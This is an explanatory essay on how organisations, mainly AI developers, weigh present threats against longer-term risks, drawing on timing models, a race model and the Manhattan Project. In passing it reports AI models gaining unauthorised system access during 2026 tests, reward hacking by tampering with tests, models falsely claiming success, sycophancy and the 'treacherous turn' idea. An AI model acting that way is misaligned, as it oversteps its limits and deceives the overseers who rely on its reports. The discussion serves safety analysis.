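# Trading present threats against longer-term risks when setting organisational safety priorities

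## What is being traded, and by whom

Organisations that manage dangerous technology face some dangers that are already hurting people and others that may not hurt anyone for years. The same engineers and executives usually deal with both, using the same budget. A refinery manager must fix this week's leaking valve and replace pipework that will fail in a decade. A company that builds AI models must stop criminals from misusing today's model and prepare for a much more capable one. When a deadline or an accident forces the organisation to hurry, somebody decides, openly or by default, how much staff time and money each danger gets.

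A *present threat* is a danger that is already causing harm, or that will cause harm within the current planning period if nobody acts. A *longer-term risk* is a danger that people expect to cause harm after that period, even if the work to prevent it must start now. The same danger can fall into different categories for different organisations, because a ministry may plan five years ahead while a start-up plans only as far as its next release. A danger three years away is then a present threat to the ministry and a longer-term risk to the start-up.

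### Safety effort and pressure

*Safety effort* is what an organisation puts into reducing danger: staff, money, computing power, leadership attention and launch delay. An organisation can reassign staff quickly. The AI company Anthropic seconded 150 product engineers to work mainly on security after a run of security incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Computing power matters at AI companies because safety experiments need the same chips that train and run the products. Leadership attention means the hours of the few people who can overrule everyone else, and money can't buy more of those hours. Launch delay is the time a finished product waits while safety work goes on, during which the organisation loses revenue and falls behind rivals.

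How scarce attention, funding and talent are depends on whose resources one counts. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, looked for competition over all three across the whole research field and found little over funding or talent. Donors who paid for work on advanced AI would probably not have paid for work on algorithmic bias instead, and the two subjects attracted different people. That was a fair reading of a small field in 2018, but it does not apply to a single company, where the payroll, the chips and the chief executive's time are nearly fixed for the next few months.

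*Pressure* is a deadline, rival, shortage, incident or public demand that gives an organisation more to lose by waiting. One kind often leads to another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported days later. Public demand followed when the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter calling its first answers "troubling on its own terms".

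### Two choices that look similar

People often confuse the choice between present threats and longer-term risks with the choice between safety and product. The product choice determines the total safety effort, and a company could double that total and still devote all of it to this month's problems. The 150 engineers Anthropic seconded came from product work, so moving them enlarged the safety effort. If Anthropic had taken them from research on future models, it would have been trading later safety for present safety. Delaying a launch involves both choices, because each week of delay sets the product back and the company still has to decide which danger to work on that week.

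People also confuse this trade-off with the moral question of whether future people matter as much as people alive now. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects the debate over longtermism to the relative priority of immediate and distant harms from AI, and to the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change. A safety manager can leave most of this debate open. If a disaster may come in four years, nearly all its victims are alive today, so someone who cares nothing for unborn generations still has reason to prevent it. Someone can also choose to work on current AI without believing that future people matter less. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that people do this work for different reasons. Some want to put people alive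 today first, which is the only one of these reasons that is a moral view about whom to help. Some think advanced AI is too far off or too hard to predict, and others think today's problems are as grave as any to come.

### Three meanings of "longer-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone's larger complaint is that "near-term" and "long-term" mix four dimensions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, a biased algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such cases because neither label fits them.

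For an organisation dividing up its effort, three dates do most of the work.

- The *harm date* is when people get hurt.
- The *start date* is when prevention has to begin, roughly the harm date minus the time the prevention takes. Harm expected in six years, with a remedy that takes six years to build, has a start date of today.
- The *learning date* is when the organisation finds out whether its work succeeded.

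Confusion between when a harm would occur and when work on it should start has sidetracked one well-known argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by using survey data to argue that it was not close. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who retell the exchange, think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable the work was *today*.

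The expected date of harm has also moved closer. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that as late as 2021 forecasts tended to put the critical breakthrough in AI decades away, and that many now put it less than ten years away. He proposes dropping "long-term" for an event that many leading experts think may happen this decade. David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK institute, objects in *Alignment and safety part one* that the phrase "long-term safety" implied that extinction risk was far off. Both are right about the everyday meaning of "long-term". Defining it by an organisation's planning period avoids the problem, because a risk three years away is still beyond the planning period of a company that plans by the quarter.

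The learning date gets the least discussion, and it can be late even when the harm is immediate. According to Anthropic's account, relayed in the Casar letter, the earliest of its 2026 incidents took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, even though misuse of a current model is an immediate threat.

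### Frontier developers and their safety staff

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as large systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legal archive AGORA). The law classes a frontier developer as "large" if its revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

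Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how one such company splits the work. *Security* staff protect the models from theft, sabotage and manipulation. *Alignment* staff try to make sure a model behaves as its developer intends and does not cause harm of its own accord. Misuse prevention, which Anthropic calls *safeguards*, deals with people who want to do something dangerous with the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists the tasks involved: writing usage policies, influencing training, testing for harmful outputs, enforcing the rules in real time and watching for new kinds of attack.

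This division only loosely matches when the risks arise. In Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, research teams investigate possible future risks, such as AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, while the safeguards team tests policy topics with outside experts. But alignment work can also concern a product about to ship. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a search for the kinds of user query that make a model act out of character, so that staff can find such failures before release. Intent does not separate the teams cleanly either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety by the avoidance of *unintended* harm, but in the 2026 incidents the intruder was the model itself, so safety and security staff faced the same problem.

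### Four cases

| Case | Harm date | Start date | Learning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Theft possible any day; injury perhaps much later | Before the weights exist | Perhaps never |
| Reward hacking in training | Now, as bad work; possibly worse in later models | During current training | Partly now, partly after release |
| A chatbot's effect on a user in crisis | Now | Now | Late or never for most users |
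| Loss of control over a more capable successor | After the current planning period | Now, if the methods take years | Possibly only once the successor is running |

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A theft could happen at any time, so it is a present threat if the theft itself counts as the harm. Under SB 53, however, stolen weights become a "critical safety incident" only when death or bodily injury results, which could be years later. Either way, security has to be in place before the weights exist, because a company cannot recall a stolen copy. The company may not know that a theft has happened, because an undetected theft and a successful defence look the same from inside.

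*Reward hacking* is a model earning a high training score without doing the task the score was meant to measure, for example by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass. The immediate harm is work that looks finished but isn't. The longer-term worry, which researchers now study in experiments, is that a habit of cheating grows into something worse. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* acknowledges that the company's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Repairing a faulty training exercise therefore counts as present work when classified by when the harm occurs, but the staff doing it may have to wait for a later model to learn whether they cured the habit or only removed one opportunity for it.

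A *user in crisis* who confides in a chatbot is already at risk, and a model that flatters and agrees with everything may make things worse. The harm date and the start date are both now, but the learning date may never come, because the company may not hear what happened after the conversation ended. Frameworks built around disasters also tend to leave this case out. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds, so harm to one user falls outside it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm, and that some definitions of catastrophic harm exclude such harms. Legislators have taken up these harms in other bills, with some US states considering legislation on companion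 chatbots and mental health treatment alongside their frontier model bills, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

*Loss of control over a more capable successor* is the standard longer-term risk, and the harm would indeed come later. But work on it may need to start today, because nobody has a convincing method for preventing it yet or knows how long finding one will take. Häggström explains why the learning date, when developers would find out about the danger, is so troublesome. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario, an AI system hides its aims or abilities until it is strong enough to act on them. If that is possible, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety. The risk is also not entirely separate from the present, since a current model has already acted outside its limits on a small scale. According to the Casar letter, the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model correctly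 identified that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

People disagree about whether the user in crisis and the runaway successor belong to one field. Krueger says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, and broadened it to cover things like self-driving cars that don't crash. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch as saying that such people used the term as "a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk". As it grew vaguer, some of them wanted a narrower term, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "existential safety" and openly sets other safety and social issues aside.

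The practical argument for defining AI safety narrowly is that organisations have limited capacity. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* argues by analogy that the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, would do none of its work well if it also had to fight discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. Critics answer that attention to improbable catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the distraction argument. Häggström could find only two preliminary studies of this. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive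 of work on AI ethics. He calls neither conclusive, and neither covered a company with a fixed budget.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the fullest case for defining AI safety broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that different harms have overlapping causes, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They add that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They respond to the objection that a broad definition would reduce work on catastrophic risks by saying that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete on its merits. They suspect it would not win, but they offer no estimate. Their reply also depends on someone comparing the merits fairly, and under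 pressure a known harm that people have complained about has an obvious advantage over one that hasn't happened.

Counting papers does not settle the matter, because the counts depend on how safety is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found mostly practical engineering, with the largest group on noisy data and outliers. But their search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 conference papers and found that direct harms to society come up in 78% of the papers on ethics but in only 11% of those on safety. Part of that gap comes from their method, because they told their classifier to file research on harms to people and groups under ethics. They offer stronger evidence from the companies' own safety frameworks,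 most of which have no trigger for discriminatory harm. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere are exceptions.

How an institution defines safety affects where it directs its effort. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister promised work on everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the responsible minister renamed it the AI Security Institute and wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament (2025) that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same letter, the minister kept present threats such as fraud and child sexual abuse on the institute's list, along with chemical and biological weapons, so the work was narrowed by type of harm.

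## When early work on a distant risk is worth its cost

However an organisation defines safety, it has to decide when to work on each danger. People who start early on a distant risk could have been preventing harm this year instead, and they may end up solving the wrong problem. A few researchers have tried to work out when starting early is still worthwhile. They wrote mainly for donors and scientists concerned with existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), so some of their assumptions need changing for a company.

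### Why an hour of work changes in value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) starts with a problem he calls nearsightedness, which is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If nearsightedness were the only consideration, an hour of work would be worth more the later it was done.

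Ord gives four reasons to do some work early. A wrong direction does more harm the longer people follow it, so it is better to set the course early. Lasting improvements to skills or organisation bring benefits for longer if they are made sooner. Some early work greatly increases the amount of work that can be done later, and he thinks an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some work also has stages that must happen in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so it needs an early start however many people are available at the end.

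Ord finds it plausible that research on a specific risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later, and that work which builds capacity or improves direction is worth ten times as much. These are guesses without data, but if they are even roughly right, two people on the same longer-term team could differ a hundredfold in the value of what they do. An AI company would make better use of early effort by training researchers who can turn to whatever problem appears than by designing a detailed safeguard for a system nobody has built yet. Ord makes an exception for early research on a specific risk that shows whether the risk is credible or brings other scientists into the field.

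Experts surveyed around 2014 gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and Ord recommended about a decade of groundwork before a shift towards direct research. That decade has passed, and in *Broad Timelines* (2026) Ord gives 2038 as his own median date for AI that transforms the world. By his own reasoning, the balance should have moved a good way towards direct work.

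### Preparing for the earliest date

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to do direct work sooner. If a danger might come soon or late, only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others can prepare later for a late one. Extra work also helps less when a lot has already been done, and more will have been done if the danger comes late.

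To put numbers on this, Cotton-Barratt needs to know how quickly the value of extra work falls as more is done. In an earlier post, he assumes that a research problem is solved once people have put a certain amount of work into it, but that nobody knows this threshold in advance. If the threshold is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, it is reasonable to treat it as equally likely to lie in any doubling between a lowest plausible amount x and a highest plausible amount y. The chance of success after an amount of work z is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 10 researchers to 20 raises the chance of success as much as going from 40 to 80, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to 1/z.

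He then compares two scenarios, human-level AI within 20 years of 2015 ("soon") and human-level AI in the 50 years after that ("later"). The value of a little extra work on the soon scenario, divided by the value of the same work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

- how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one (median estimate 0.22)
- how relevant today's work would be to each, given nearsightedness (1.5 in favour of soon)
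- how much total work the later scenario will receive compared with the soon one (10)

These multiply to about 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario comes out roughly three times as valuable. A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all the work ever done on a problem remains a 1% increase from then on. An extra hour then matters most where the existing total is smallest. The median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the soon one, which favours the soon scenario by a factor of three. Adjusting for the soon scenario's lower probability gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario comes out about 1.5 times as valuable.

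The estimates came from between five and eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose answers varied widely. Combining all the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining all the highest gives about 153. Cotton-Barratt concludes that neither kind of work dominates and that the scenario in which the risk arrives soon may deserve more attention than its probability suggests. This reasoning gives a company one reason to prioritise present threats, which is that only its current staff can prevent harm that happens this year. Among longer-term risks, it supports prioritising those that could arrive first.

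### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask what share of its money a funder should spend each year. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. In their model, a single funder can save money at interest or spend it on safety research or on influence over AI developers. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys a little less than the one before. Research and influence combine into "preparedness". As preparedness rises, the chance that AGI goes well increases slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible dates.

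The table gives their best yearly spending rates for 2022 to 2030, all of them approximate.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that the funders they had in mind were actually spending 3% a year or less. If the problem is harder, funders should spend faster if AGI is close and slower if it is far off. A small sum achieves almost nothing on the flat early part of the curve, so a funder with time to spare does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

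The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook writes that he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". More than half the wealth behind the funding estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness is that the model handles other people's research poorly. One result is still useful for managers. The best schedule was generally only 5 to 15% better than the simple rule of spending each year's investment returns, so moderate errors in timing make fairly little difference in a model of this kind.

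The case for patience is also weaker for a company than for a donor. A donor can leave money in the bank to earn interest and use it later, but a company can't save a year of an engineer's time. If the safety staff don't work on longer-term risks this year, they will spend the time on something else.

### One hundred safety staff

In an example with illustrative numbers, a developer has 100 safety staff. If n of them work on present threats, the benefit is 3 ln(n), and if n work on longer-term risks, it is 2 ln(n). The logarithm comes from Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty.

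The best split is the one where moving a person either way gains nothing. If n people already work on a side, one more adds about 3/n for present threats and 2/n for longer-term risks. With 60 people on present threats and 40 on longer-term risks, both come to 0.05, so this split is the best one. Each side's share of the staff then equals its share of the total weight, here 3/5 and 2/5.

The longer-term weight also needs adjusting for timing. Later work will build on some of what these people produce, which raises the weight by a factor of 1.5, but the problem may turn out different from what they expected, which lowers it by a factor of 0.6. The weight becomes 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the split becomes 62.5 to 37.5. These two corrections nearly cancel, but Ord's more extreme figures could change the split much more. If the longer-term team did only the kind of work he weights at a tenth,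 the split would be about 94 to 6. If it did only the kind he weights at ten times, the split would be about 13 to 87. A manager therefore has to know what people working on longer-term risks would be doing before deciding how many there should be.

Then an emergency raises the weight on present threats from 3 to 9. The best split moves to about 83 to 17, and some 21 people, more than half the longer-term team, leave that work. Cutting longer-term work in a crisis is sensible, provided the danger really has tripled and hasn't just become more visible.

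By the same arithmetic, a manager can err by moving too many people or by failing to move them back. If the manager goes further and leaves only 5 people on longer-term work, the organisation loses about seven-eighths of what the reassignment gained and ends up barely better off than if nobody had moved. If the emergency ends and the weight falls back to 3, but the 21 people never return, each quiet quarter at 83 to 17 loses a little over half of what the move gained in an emergency quarter. Two quiet quarters therefore more than cancel the gain from one emergency quarter. A cut to longer-term work under pressure isn't enough to show that an organisation made a mistake. One also has to know how far it cut, whether the danger justified the cut and whether the people came back.

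### Work that must happen in order

In this formula, a year of someone's work has the same value whenever it is done, which is badly wrong for some work. Suppose a programme has three year-long stages, in which researchers collect cases of models misbehaving, develop a training method using those cases, and then test the method on a new generation of models. Each stage must be complete before the next can begin, and the risk arrives in exactly three years. If an emergency takes the whole team away for the second year, they finish at the end of year four, a year too late, and the work has no value for this risk.

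The smooth formula captures almost none of this. If staff-years replace staff in the formula, the interruption cuts the programme from 112.5 staff-years to 75, which lowers the calculated benefit by only about 9%. Hiring more people afterwards doesn't help if the stages can't run side by side or go any faster. The damage depends on slack, the time left before the remaining work has to start. If the risk were five years away, the programme would have two years of slack, and the interruption would use up one of them and do no other damage. A second interruption would use up the rest, and a third would stop the programme from finishing in time.

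This result is weaker for real risks, because nobody knows their dates so exactly. A one-year delay ruins the programme only if the harm falls in that year. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, an average of 4 percentage points a year. He also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI to advance quickly, gives a 27% chance of expert-level AI by 2028 and 50% by 2030, a rise of nearly 12 points a year. On figures like these, one interruption removes a modest part of the programme's expected value, and it takes several to remove most of it.

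An organisation can realistically know when a distant risk will arrive if it sets the date itself. A developer that plans to release a much more capable model in three years has a fairly good idea of when the danger will come. It can also postpone the release, so an interrupted safety programme is lost only if the developer refuses to wait for it to finish.

It is unclear how much safety work has to be done in sequence. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knew of had a time scale of a couple of years at most. Cook and Corlouer tried a version of their model in which each advance makes the next more expensive, and found that spending should then be faster. This surprised them, and they didn't explain it. Their version also has no minimum time for finishing a piece of research, so it doesn't test the three-year case.

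### The case for waiting

Some people would leave most longer-term work until the risk is closer, because it is hard to see far in advance which work will be useful. Recent progress in AI also supports waiting, since AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. The argument for waiting depends on several premises, and each could be false even if the others are true.

The case for waiting assumes that people will know more later. They will know more about what the systems look like, but they may learn the arrival date too late to act on it. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timing is unlikely to clear until events are upon us, when only the crudest responses remain. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. On his numbers, a project that needs five years has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that someone whose best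 option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. Some knowledge also comes only from doing the early research, an exception to waiting that he allowed in 2014.

The argument for waiting also assumes that better tools will arrive in time. Tools for safety research improve along with AI, but AI is also the source of the danger. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two loops, one in which AI speeds up the building of more capable AI and one in which it speeds up safety work. If the first runs fast while safety still depends on slow and scarce humans, he expects there won't be enough time. But he also gives some support for waiting, since an AI able to escape human control would probably be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Developers should therefore have such help for at least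 some period before the worst danger, though no one knows whether that period would last years or weeks.

Waiting also makes sense only if AI will be good at the research, and the evidence for that has improved a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and saw the model's score on several public tests. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to propose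 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which there was a human idea to compare, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the humans.

The comparison was biased towards the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A larger limit is that all ten faults already had public tests, which people had spent years building. When the agents worked against only one test, their gains didn't carry over to others. So a company can reasonably put off some repairs until AI can make them cheaply, provided someone has built good tests by then. It therefore makes sense to start building the tests early.

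Someone also has to be able to tell whether the AI's research is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this check could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, and people are unreliable judges of how much it proves. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The findings may also share a hidden flaw. If ten papers each suggest that the next model is safe, but all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

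Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often AI research contains errors that reviewers miss. They cite tests in which current models misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these. Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of checking. He thinks AI could use that kind of work to improve the checking of everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay points to an imbalance that may remain. A company can judge capabilities work by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may allow no second try.

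Finally, the organisation has to use the AI for safety when the time comes. Carlsmith says it might fail to because it lacks time, computing power, money, staff or leadership attention. He calls these failures extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to them. A company that puts off longer-term work because this year is too busy is counting on a calmer year later, when its models will be more capable and its rivals probably no slower. It will also need experts to guide the AI and check its results. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few such experts and few examples of good work to train an AI on, and a company that waits does nothing to increase either.

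## Rivals as the present threat

The pressure on a company from its rivals may never ease. The company may be willing to test a product for six more months, but fear that a competitor will overtake it in that time. Being overtaken is a present threat because customers can leave within weeks, while an accident made more likely by rushing may happen years later or never. So the company accepts more longer-term risk to avoid falling behind now. If its rivals reason the same way, they all push each other to move faster.

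### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning as a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

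A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure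 is above 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, this gives s = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both teams kept to full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. But full safety isn't stable. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, the first team's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60% and its expected payoff from 0.50 to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut safety too.

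The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, a larger field can be safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions, because its safety level is its lead over the second team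 divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured μ or e for a real industry. The model also treats every precaution as a handicap, although some safety work makes a product easier to sell. It does show that a race can produce a disaster that no team wants, even if every team understands the risk. But it assumes that the rivals really are racing, and that assumption was mistaken in the best-documented case.

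### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear of a German bomb. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, later explained that he hadn't dropped the idea because Britain and Germany were at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had probably had it too. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew what he knew.

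*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) argues that racing Germany to the bomb was reasonable on the evidence of the time. Germany had made a political commitment earlier than the United States, and it could afford a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the whole Manhattan Project. But in 1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept their programme small.

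This history also complicates the claim that ignorance makes a race safer. In late 1942 the Americans realised that Germany might use radioactive material from a reactor to poison food supplies. They knew almost nothing about German progress, so some of them began theoretical work on such weapons, stopping only when further analysis suggested that a German attack of this kind was unlikely. Ord concludes that news of a close rival speeds a race up and news of a distant one slows it down, and that it is hard to tell which effect is larger on average. He thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got.

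Evidence that the German effort had stalled arrived gradually. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to as early as that summer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered in January 1944 that he couldn't treat the conclusion as final while any definite possibility of a German weapon remained. That standard is very hard to meet, because failing to find a secret project never proves that there isn't one. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the Alsos Mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies, captured papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* includes a recollection by the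 mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the matter and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

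The people in charge had acquired other purposes. In April 1945, Groves justified the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and argued that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). His statement of purpose didn't mention Germany. According to Rotblat, Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Money mattered too. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Most of the scientists knew little of these discussions. IEER's *Always the target* reports that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target by May 1943, and that the project's own historian said the scientists had no idea of this.

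Continuing was not obviously wrong, because the war with Japan was a present threat and many estimates of the deaths in an invasion far exceeded the number who would die in the bombings. Ord accepts that this argument had some force, but he blames the need for an invasion on the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, which he thinks served no military purpose. Whether or not continuing was right, the original justification had gone, and the project's leaders never stopped to ask whether the new ones were good enough. The resources stayed in place after the emergency passed, as could happen in the earlier example of 100 safety staff.

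Rotblat's departure was less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British partly pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home to a Communist mentor, which had caused a diplomatic row with the Americans, so it suited the head of the British mission to remove people who weren't British citizens. Rotblat's convictions were real, but his departure isn't clear evidence that one person's conscience could overcome the pressure to continue. Security officials also forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

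The scientists' most careful objection came in June 1945 from a committee at the Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) agreed that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for speed. They warned that without an international agreement an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, America should delay it by keeping the weapon hidden while building a larger stockpile.

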